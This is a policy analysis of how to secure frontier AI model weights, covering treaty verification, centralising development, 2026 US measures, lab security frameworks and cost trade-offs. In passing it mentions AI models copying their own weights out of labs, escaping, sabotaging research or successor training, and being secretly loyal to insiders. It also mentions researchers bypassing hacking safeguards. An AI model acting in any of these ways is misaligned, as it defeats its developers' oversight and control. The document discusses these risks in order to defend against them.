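In the MIRI draft, the security terms in the articles on training mainly protect what developers show to inspectors. For example, inspectors "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility." Those articles do not set a general standard for protecting finished weights. They also let the joint technical body request copies of models during and after training, which would give thieves another target.

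The two related drafts differ on who sees information about declared training runs. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the international agency keep it confidential unless the agency finds a violation. The MIRI draft has the technical body share it with the US and Chinese governments so that each can check for itself. Sharing should make cheating harder to hide, but it also gives each government more knowledge of the other's methods.

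The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes closest to requiring labs to secure their weights. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes the treaty and calls for "complementary audits of models, information security and governance practices". Governments would enforce the audit results and could pause a model's development. A summary of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, lists ways to check compliance, including customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres, and routine or surprise inspections. Most of these methods would detect undeclared chips, but only the audits and inspections could show whether a lab was protecting its weights.

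A Narrow Path, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on licences and on regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". That independence would be hard to achieve in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. The plan's ban on models that can break out would address a model stealing its own weights, but not theft by a foreign spy. Regulators could add weight security to the conditions of each licence.

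Nuclear law offers a precedent for a more direct duty to protect weights. An amended convention, in force since 2016, requires its parties, including the United States and China, to protect nuclear material and facilities on their territory against theft and sabotage. The convention has no compulsory inspections, though the International Atomic Energy Agency sends advisers to countries that ask for them. A similar agreement on weights would be fairly easy to sign, but each side would have to rely on the other's account of how well its labs were protected.

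### Can inspectors check without seeing the weights?

An inspector who can see how a lab protects its weights also learns how someone might steal them. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. This problem would be particularly serious under their draft because both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site to approve a medium-sized training run.

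Some checks would reveal much less. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify training rules:

1. During training, the chips occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors choose some fingerprints and check that the record accounts for them, by rerunning parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

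If those computers report only whether the results match, the inspectors never need to see the weights. This could show that a developer had obeyed a limit on training, but not that nobody had copied the finished model.

A limit on outgoing data would address theft more directly. Inspectors could seal a device onto a data centre's outside connection to cap outgoing data at one megabyte a second without reading it. At that rate, a 2-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave, although compression would shorten this. The data centre could still send users about 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. The device would not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building, so the lab would also need physical security.

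The MIRI team cites an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring, secure enough to resist a state that cheats secretly, would take two to five years to develop. The team knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate, and it thinks inspectors will need physical access to chips until such chips are available.

Checking for the highest levels of security would be harder still. To find out whether a lab could resist a top-priority Chinese operation, someone would have to attack it with tools as good as China's best. No intelligence service would want to reveal such tools to an international inspector. RAND's experts disagreed about what would work at SL4 and SL5, so an inspector might not know what to certify. Inspectors could probably check more basic protections, such as limits on who can copy the weights and monitoring of large transfers. These protections would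 help most against criminals and weaker states.

### Why would a state want its rival's labs to be secure?

A state that hopes to steal from its rival has a reason to want the rival's security to stay weak. It may also prefer weak security so that it can monitor the rival's progress or sabotage a project that threatens it. Because China is behind, it would lose more than the United States if both countries' labs became secure.

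But if an American lab is easy for China to rob, Russia, North Korea or a criminal gang may rob it too, and could use the model against China. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants an AI agent to copy itself out of a lab, and security against theft would make that harder as well. If the two countries had agreed to slow AI development, each would also want to stop a third country from overtaking them with a stolen model.

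Governments have paid to secure other countries' weapons for similar reasons. From 1991, the United States helped Russia and other former Soviet states protect and dismantle their nuclear arsenals. After 2001, it reportedly spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, although Pakistan would not let Americans see exactly where the equipment went. On the same day as the 2015 hacking promise, the White House announced an annual dialogue with China on nuclear security.

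These examples suggest that a state will help with security when it fears other thieves more than it wants access for itself. China might well accept protections at roughly SL3, which would keep out criminals but not its own best hackers. It is much less likely to agree to SL4 or SL5 unless it gets something in return, such as reliable information about American models or a limit on how fast the United States develops them.

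### What the 2026 declarations contain

None of the main terms reported from this year's declarations is a specific duty to secure weights.

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments between the Trump administration and American companies, so it doesn't bind other countries. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could cover weight security.

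Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. An alert about a stolen model could help other labs and governments prepare, if the victim noticed the theft and counted it as a serious incident.

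UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Countries have not yet agreed on a text. The framework could include a duty to secure model weights, but China and the United States would first have to agree on what outsiders could inspect. They could start discussing this sooner in their new bilateral dialogue on AI.

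## Does the risk of theft justify centralising AI development?

The risk of theft alone probably does not justify centralising AI development. It is a good reason for the US government to help protect frontier labs and to require strong security from them, but the government could do nearly all of this without merging them. A single project would have fewer places to protect, but it would also gather the country's best models and methods in one place and put a few people in control of them.

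### Options between private labs and a state project

| Arrangement | What the government does | Who owns the models |
|---|---|---|
| Security help | Shares intelligence, vets staff and tests defences for companies that want it | Companies |
| Mandatory standards | Sets security rules and checks that companies follow them | Companies |
| Security-cleared facilities | Restricts work on the most dangerous models to vetted staff at audited sites | Companies |
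| Public-private consortium | Runs one training project with companies, which sell its models | Shared |
| Nationalisation | Owns and runs the whole project | The state |

Much of the debate is about projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all intellectual work. In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it.

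The government might be able to centralise AI development without buying any companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. The act also gives the president some control over the distribution of scarce materials. If the government used that power to take most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether it could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

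A consortium could centralise only part of AI development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, suggests a central project that handles only the main phase of training and the safety tests. The project would have to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt and sell these models.

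### What a government can offer that companies lack

Unlike a company, a government can read a foreign intelligence service's messages to find out whom that service is trying to recruit. It can also investigate an employee's finances and foreign contacts in depth, and prosecute people who leak classified information.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wants frontier labs to have this kind of protection. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes rules that get stricter as models get more dangerous:

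- Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate models would have to test them for safety and publish some information, while the state enforced secrecy around the weights and new algorithms.
- For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, require security clearances for staff, and classify both the models and the methods used to build them.

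Arnold mainly argues that a government that waits for a proven theft will be too late, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months. Dean allows a year for getting from SL3 to SL5, which fits this argument.

But Arnold says that a full Manhattan-style programme may not be necessary. The government already vets the staff of many competing defence contractors and shares intelligence with them, and it could do the same for several AI companies. The only security benefit that strictly requires a merger is having fewer sites and people to protect.

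### Would one project be harder to rob?

Forethought gives the most careful public answer to this question. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard.
2. It would have more money and closer access to government expertise.
3. Other things being equal, its weights would therefore be harder to steal.
4. But rivals would want them more, and might attack harder and sooner.
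5. It is therefore unclear whether a theft would become less likely.

Having fewer systems could greatly reduce the risk of theft. Suppose three labs each have an independent 20% chance of having their best model stolen in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If a merged project were as secure as each lab is now, merging would cut the risk to 20%. The merged project's risk would have to more than double, to 49%, to cancel the gain.

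The gain from centralising shrinks if the labs share a weakness. If one flaw in common software would let a thief into all three, the combined risk could already be close to 20%. Forethought also points out that some risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so a project larger than all the labs it replaced could be easier to enter. This matters most for algorithmic insights. If about 1,000 people know each company's secrets, as Dean estimated, merging three companies and sharing everything could leave 3,000 people knowing the secrets of all three.

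The point about resources is less convincing, because the government could give several labs the same help or make them pay for equivalent protection. If this cut each lab's risk from 20% to 7%, their combined risk would be about 20%, the same as for the merged project. That would be hard to achieve, though, because each lab would need to be nearly three times as secure as the single project.

Merging AI labs into one project might not make China try much harder to steal model weights, because any lab with the world's best model is probably already near the top of its list of targets. A merger could still lead China to attack sooner, before the new project had its defences in place. A stronger motive probably wouldn't help criminals and weaker states if they couldn't get past the better defences. Forethought similarly expects centralisation to do more to keep models from such groups than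 from China.

The answer depends mainly on whether the government could protect several labs as well as one. Forethought sees no reason why it couldn't, but its writers acknowledge that they are not security experts. Very few people know how to defend a site against a top-priority operation by a capable state, and there may not be enough of them to protect three companies. Such a shortage would be a good reason to put the most dangerous models in one guarded facility. Each company could have its own locked section there and continue to compete with the others.

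### The costs of a single project

A successful attack on a merged project would do more damage. If pooling chips and ideas lengthened the American lead, a theft would erase more of it, and a single act of sabotage could stop all frontier training in the country.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and no competitor would push it to sell its best models to the public. A small group inside could more easily train an AI that was secretly loyal to them. Congress could write checks and balances into law, but a project with vastly better AI than anyone else might be able to ignore them. Competition between companies would be harder to remove, because each company is trying to survive.

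This argument is strong if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of a state project expect. If it doesn't, a single project would be less dangerous, but there would also be much less reason to create one.

Some remedies for concentrated power weaken security. Forethought suggests that a government could require a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would limit the developer's lead, but it would also put valuable weights on more companies' servers.

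Strict vetting could deprive the project of some of its best researchers, many of whom come from abroad. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to its two best models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The government exempted them two weeks later, but only for one of the models. A permanent rule like this could drive researchers to other countries, and they would take what they know with them.

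A state project would probably also be more bureaucratic, and with no rival teams it might try fewer ideas. Pooling chips could outweigh both effects. China might respond to such a project by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal weights, or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. If China pooled its chips, it would also get more out of a stolen model.

### Does secrecy feed an arms race?

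Treating labs as national security assets can make a race more dangerous even if the labs stay separate. Classification can hide safety problems from people who could fix them. It also reduces contact between scientists in rival countries, so each government knows less about the other's progress and may plan for the worst.

The Manhattan Project gives some support to each part of this argument. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, a visiting scientist found workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant storing enriched uranium in ways that could have caused a deadly chain reaction. Secrecy had kept the workers from learning that water makes such a reaction possible with far less uranium than a bomb needs. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain, and the plant changed its procedures.

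Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a crash programme. In November 1944, American investigators found documents showing how far behind Germany was. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news.

Secrecy can also alert a rival. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so the letter may not have been decisive. In 1946, an American law ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which decided a few months later to build its own bomb.

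However, secrecy may have slowed German nuclear research in the same period. American physicists did not publish their finding that pure graphite works well in reactors, and German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Governments also don't always assume the worst about a secretive rival. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949.

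The Manhattan Project also suggests that centralisation does not reliably protect secrets from spies. It had military guards, vetting and strict limits on who could know what, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The project did keep its secrets from most outsiders, which fits Forethought's view of who a single project would stop.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) criticises another effect of security rhetoric, arguing that governments and companies use the fear of a rival to justify dropping safety rules. He thinks this fails even as a security policy, because any lead it gains soon disappears. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In his view, deregulation then leaves every country exposed to AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or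 build biological weapons.

Short leads are a good argument against racing without rules, but a weaker one against protecting weights. Leads may be short partly because so much gets out through publication, distillation and departing staff, and better security would make them last longer. Arnold starts from the same rivalry and concludes that the riskiest labs need far more regulation.

Supporters of tight security also reply that rivals already treat the labs as targets, so leaving them exposed won't reduce tensions. Arnold calls Chinese spying on American AI labs "very likely" and cites a former FBI director, who said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. That figure covers all kinds of spying, so it is weak evidence about AI labs in particular. But frontier models are so valuable that it would be surprising if no foreign intelligence service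 were trying to get into the labs.

The risk of theft justifies secrecy about weights and training methods, but not about accidents or the results of safety tests, which researchers elsewhere need to know about. These two kinds of information are sometimes hard to separate. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. Still, a government could classify a model's weights while requiring the developer to report what went wrong with the model.

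Inside a classified project, staff would need another way to raise concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a process like the one at America's nuclear regulator, where a panel from outside the employee's chain of command has to resolve a technical objection. A representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. These protections are sensible, but they would depend on the government continuing to respect them once the public could no longer see what was happening.

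### How far the United States moved in 2026

The US government became much more involved in the labs in 2026, mostly without taking control of their security. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early access to models. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners got them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

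The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, has more to do with theft. It gave agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, test defences and strengthen data centres. The memorandum also called for a plan to build high-security computing sites for the government's own AI work. The partnerships are close to the mildest option in the table, since companies can decline the help.

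The licence order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June was much harsher. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off the two models, Mythos and Fable, for everyone. The order followed reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

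Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the government's worry about foreign military intelligence, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely is not an export. Politics may also have played a part. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects the administration was punishing a company it disliked. If so, officials might also misuse their power over a single national project.

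RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. The administration reportedly finished its early-access scheme in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the scheme covers, or whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. Allies who can't get access have one more reason to build their own models or steal existing ones.

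On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its announced task is to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead, with outreach to groups including consumers and religious organisations. The announcement does not mention protecting weights, although an intelligence chief is well placed to warn labs about spies.

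None of this amounts to nationalisation, and the people who have come closest to proposing it had reasons other than theft. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from "oligarchs". Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that Trump is interested in government stakes in AI companies as a way to share the profits with the public. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that Sam Altman has floated stakes of 5%. A 5% stake would give the government some of the profits but no control over who can copy the weights.

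## When is stronger lab security worth its cost, and how high should it rank?

Protecting model weights from criminals and insiders is worth the cost for almost any frontier model. Protecting them from the most capable states costs much more, and the case for doing so is strongest once a model can do much of AI research. At that point, security belongs near the top of a lab's safety priorities, but it can't replace work on making the model do what people intend.

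### At what capability does theft threaten national security?

Theft becomes a national security problem when the stolen model can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't. This threshold rises as open-weight models improve. A Chinese open-weight model caught up with Claude Mythos Preview in hacking within about five months.

The leading developers set their thresholds in advance, in documents they write themselves. The table compares the latest published versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

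| Developer | Biology | Cyberattack | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps at least its current protections; recommends about SL4 industry-wide for models that help create novel weapons | No threshold | Plans research into much stronger security; recommends about SL4 industry-wide |
| Google DeepMind | "Security level 2+" | "Security level 2+" | SL3 when AI substantially speeds up progress; SL4 when it can replace any team improving AI |
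| OpenAI | Security controls at the "High" level | Security controls at "High" | Security controls at "High" |

DeepMind added level 2+ in April. It means SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that aren't states.

Anthropic's policy changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Since February, it has separated its plans from its recommendations for the industry, and SL4 appears only among the recommendations. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. It recommends roughly SL4 for developers of such models, but the more careful labs are aiming for about SL3. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. The delay would last until it could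 make a strong safety case.

OpenAI had to decide how to handle a dangerous model while developing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version did not specify a response to "Critical" abilities, the level above High. In August 2026, OpenAI began revising the framework because its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun adding protections, including stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released Astra two days later.

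DeepMind sets fairly low security levels for biology and hacking. It thinks the small groups that would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model. That is probably true, but a more capable thief could sell or leak a copy to them. For hacking, it expects automated defences to adapt, so it doubts that stronger security would be worth the harm to innovation. The hacking argument is more persuasive, especially if free models catch up within months.

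DeepMind at first recommends only SL3 for models that speed up research, because it expects the speed-up to depend on building the models into a company's workflow, and a thief wouldn't get that workflow with the weights. It recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate research, because a thief with enough compute could quickly use them to build something much more powerful.

### Does security pay if only one lab adopts it?

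DeepMind says its recommendations will work only if "the entire frontier AI field applies them". A thief who wants a frontier model can choose the lab that is easiest to steal from.

Suppose three labs have equally good models, and a thief has a 20% chance per year of stealing from any lab it attacks. If one lab cuts its risk to 5%, a thief who attacks only one target will go elsewhere and still have a 20% chance. If the thief attacks all three independently, the chance of at least one theft falls from 49% to 39%, or to 14% if all three labs make the same improvement. A lab acting alone therefore provides at most about a quarter of the benefit of joint action.

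The argument is much weaker when one lab is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere. The argument also gives every lab an excuse to wait. DeepMind lets itself use weaker security than it recommends, as long as it matches how other labs protect similar models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

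### What American state laws require

A law could make every lab improve its security at once, but state laws so far mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and describe how they protect unreleased weights. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fines depend on what each developer commits to, they have less force when its framework is weak. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%.

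SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Developers would not have to report that an intelligence service had stolen a model for its own research.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The Illinois law is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits could show whether labs keep their promises, but none of the three laws appears to set a minimum level of protection such as SL3.

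### What would SL5 take?

The most detailed plan for stopping top-priority state operations comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that involves security engineers from frontier labs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This preliminary draft, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that need years of preparation.

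Besides weights, the standard protects research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and outputs that a rival could use for distillation.

Its main use case is a lab approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to get more of its value from using models internally than from selling access, so it would lose less by cutting the models off from the internet. The lab would keep the weights in especially restricted systems inside a larger isolated network and run AI-designed experiments elsewhere in that network.

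The draft identifies several obstacles:

- Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and new hardware features take years to develop.
- Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.
- Nobody can reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has designed to corrupt a model.
- Large transfers of weights between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

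Ryan Greenblatt thinks that once AI makes research ten times as fast, labs need enough security that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal the weights would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. Soon afterwards, he would want similar protection for algorithmic secrets, and against intruders using the model on the lab's own chips.

Greenblatt is less sure that security against state attackers would be the top concern if research labour had sped up tenfold but overall progress had not, though he would still want SL5. Cotra estimates that research labour at Anthropic has already sped up by about that much.

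A reader with experience in formal security work replied that nobody could protect a file in regular use that well for two years. The reader also expected labs to reject the necessary isolation, and preferred to prepare for the consequences of a theft. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether such protection is achievable, so Greenblatt's target may be what labs need and still be out of reach.

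### What does security cost?

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how much time and compute stronger security takes. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute for the work it covered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine", but that overstates it because the monitoring doesn't cover everything the chips do. OpenAI was trying to contain its own models, and keeping out spies could take quite different amounts of time and compute, though isolation and monitoring help with both.

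Stronger security also makes work less convenient for staff. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that didn't require direct access to weights, and to grant temporary access only with a stated reason and an employee's approval (Anthropic, 2026). SL5 would be much stricter. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present in secure areas, and nobody could experiment with code interactively on the systems holding the weights. This would slow some safety research too, because people who study a model's inner workings need those systems.

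The lab would also have to pay for shielded buildings and specialised equipment years before it was sure it needed them.

Security that slows research helps a lab keep its lead only if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the delay it causes. Suppose a theft would erase six months of the lab's lead. Security that slows the lab by 10% sets it back 1.2 months a year, so it protects the lead on balance only if it cuts the annual chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6).

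| Slowdown | Progress lost each year | Cut in theft risk needed if theft erases six months | Cut needed if theft erases one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 months | 2 points | 12 points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 points | 60 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 points | Not worthwhile |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 40 points | Not worthwhile |

The last column applies to a public model three months ahead of the best free one, if a thief needs two months to get the stolen copy running.

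Faster research makes both delay and theft more damaging. In the earlier example of a fivefold speed-up, security measures that slow research by 10% for ten months set the leader back by five months of research at the old pace. A theft takes away eight months of the leader's advantage if the thief has a fifth of its compute and labour, and 40 months if the thief matches it in both. To be worthwhile, the measures would have to cut the chance of theft by about 63 percentage points in the first case but only 13 in the second. These figures leave out misuse, further leaks and repeated thefts, all of which strengthen the case for security.

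### Should security come before other safety work?

Many other safety measures stop working when someone steals the weights. Suppose a model's safeguards prevent 90% of serious misuse, but there is a 40% chance that a thief takes the weights and removes the safeguards. On average, the safeguards then prevent 54% of serious misuse (0.9 × 0.6). Improving them to 95% raises this to 57%, while cutting the chance of theft to 30% raises it to 63%. Not every thief would misuse the model, so the example exaggerates the benefit of security. Still, a lab with good safeguards and weak security should probably work on security next.

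Security also takes longer to build than many other protections. A developer can add a filter to a finished model, but it can't quickly redesign its chips or data centres.

The main argument for ranking security lower is that it does little about a misaligned model in its own lab. Such a model could sabotage research or the training of its successors without being stolen. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said its main worries about automated AI research generally involved sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not stolen weights. Anthropic's current recommendations cover both sabotage and theft. Thiergart and colleagues say defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to escape, but a lab would still need other ways to check whether it could trust the model's work.

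SL5 is probably unattainable, which is a reason to doubt the most expensive security measures but not the basic ones that stop criminals. Open-weight models are also improving fast, which weakens the case for protecting publicly deployed models and, to a lesser extent, internal ones.

Stronger security could also entrench the leading company, because only the richest companies could afford SL5, and a company whose weights nobody can steal would keep its advantage for longer. This is a reason to pair strong security with outside oversight, particularly if the leader is automating its own research.

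Expert rankings don't settle the question. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July, ranks projects within AI security but doesn't compare them with alignment or other safety work. Its experts rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage most important. Two hardware projects for protecting weights came fourth and eighth for importance, but neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The experts rated a shared library of security resources most cost-effective, followed by specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks.

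This is useful evidence that there are cheap steps to take first, but it reflects the views of a small group. Fourteen people took part in the workshop that scored the projects, and seven others judged how difficult each project would be. Three of the agenda's writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from the recommendations. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked for bias.

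### How timing and rivals change the ranking

| Assumption | Effect on priorities |
|---|---|
| AI that automates most research is several years away | Start building SL5 now, since labs have time to finish it |
| It arrives within a year | Put basic protections, theft detection and alignment first, since SL5 won't be ready |
| The likely thief has plenty of chips | Rank security higher, because the thief could use a stolen model to do much more research |
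| Rivals are nearly level or will soon have a free equivalent | Rank security lower, because a theft gains them little |
| Other labs with equally good models stay exposed | Favour common standards over expensive protection at one lab |
| The lab's own model may be badly misaligned | Rank alignment and internal monitoring higher |

In late 2026, AI already appears to be speeding up research considerably, and SL5 is at least two years away on the task force's timetable. Labs should therefore finish the protections that stop criminals and insiders, then concentrate stronger protections on the few internal models that contribute most to AI research. They should also begin the slow work towards SL5, but they can't count on having it before they need it. Alignment and internal monitoring deserve at least equal priority, because labs will rely on these models whether or not anyone steals them.
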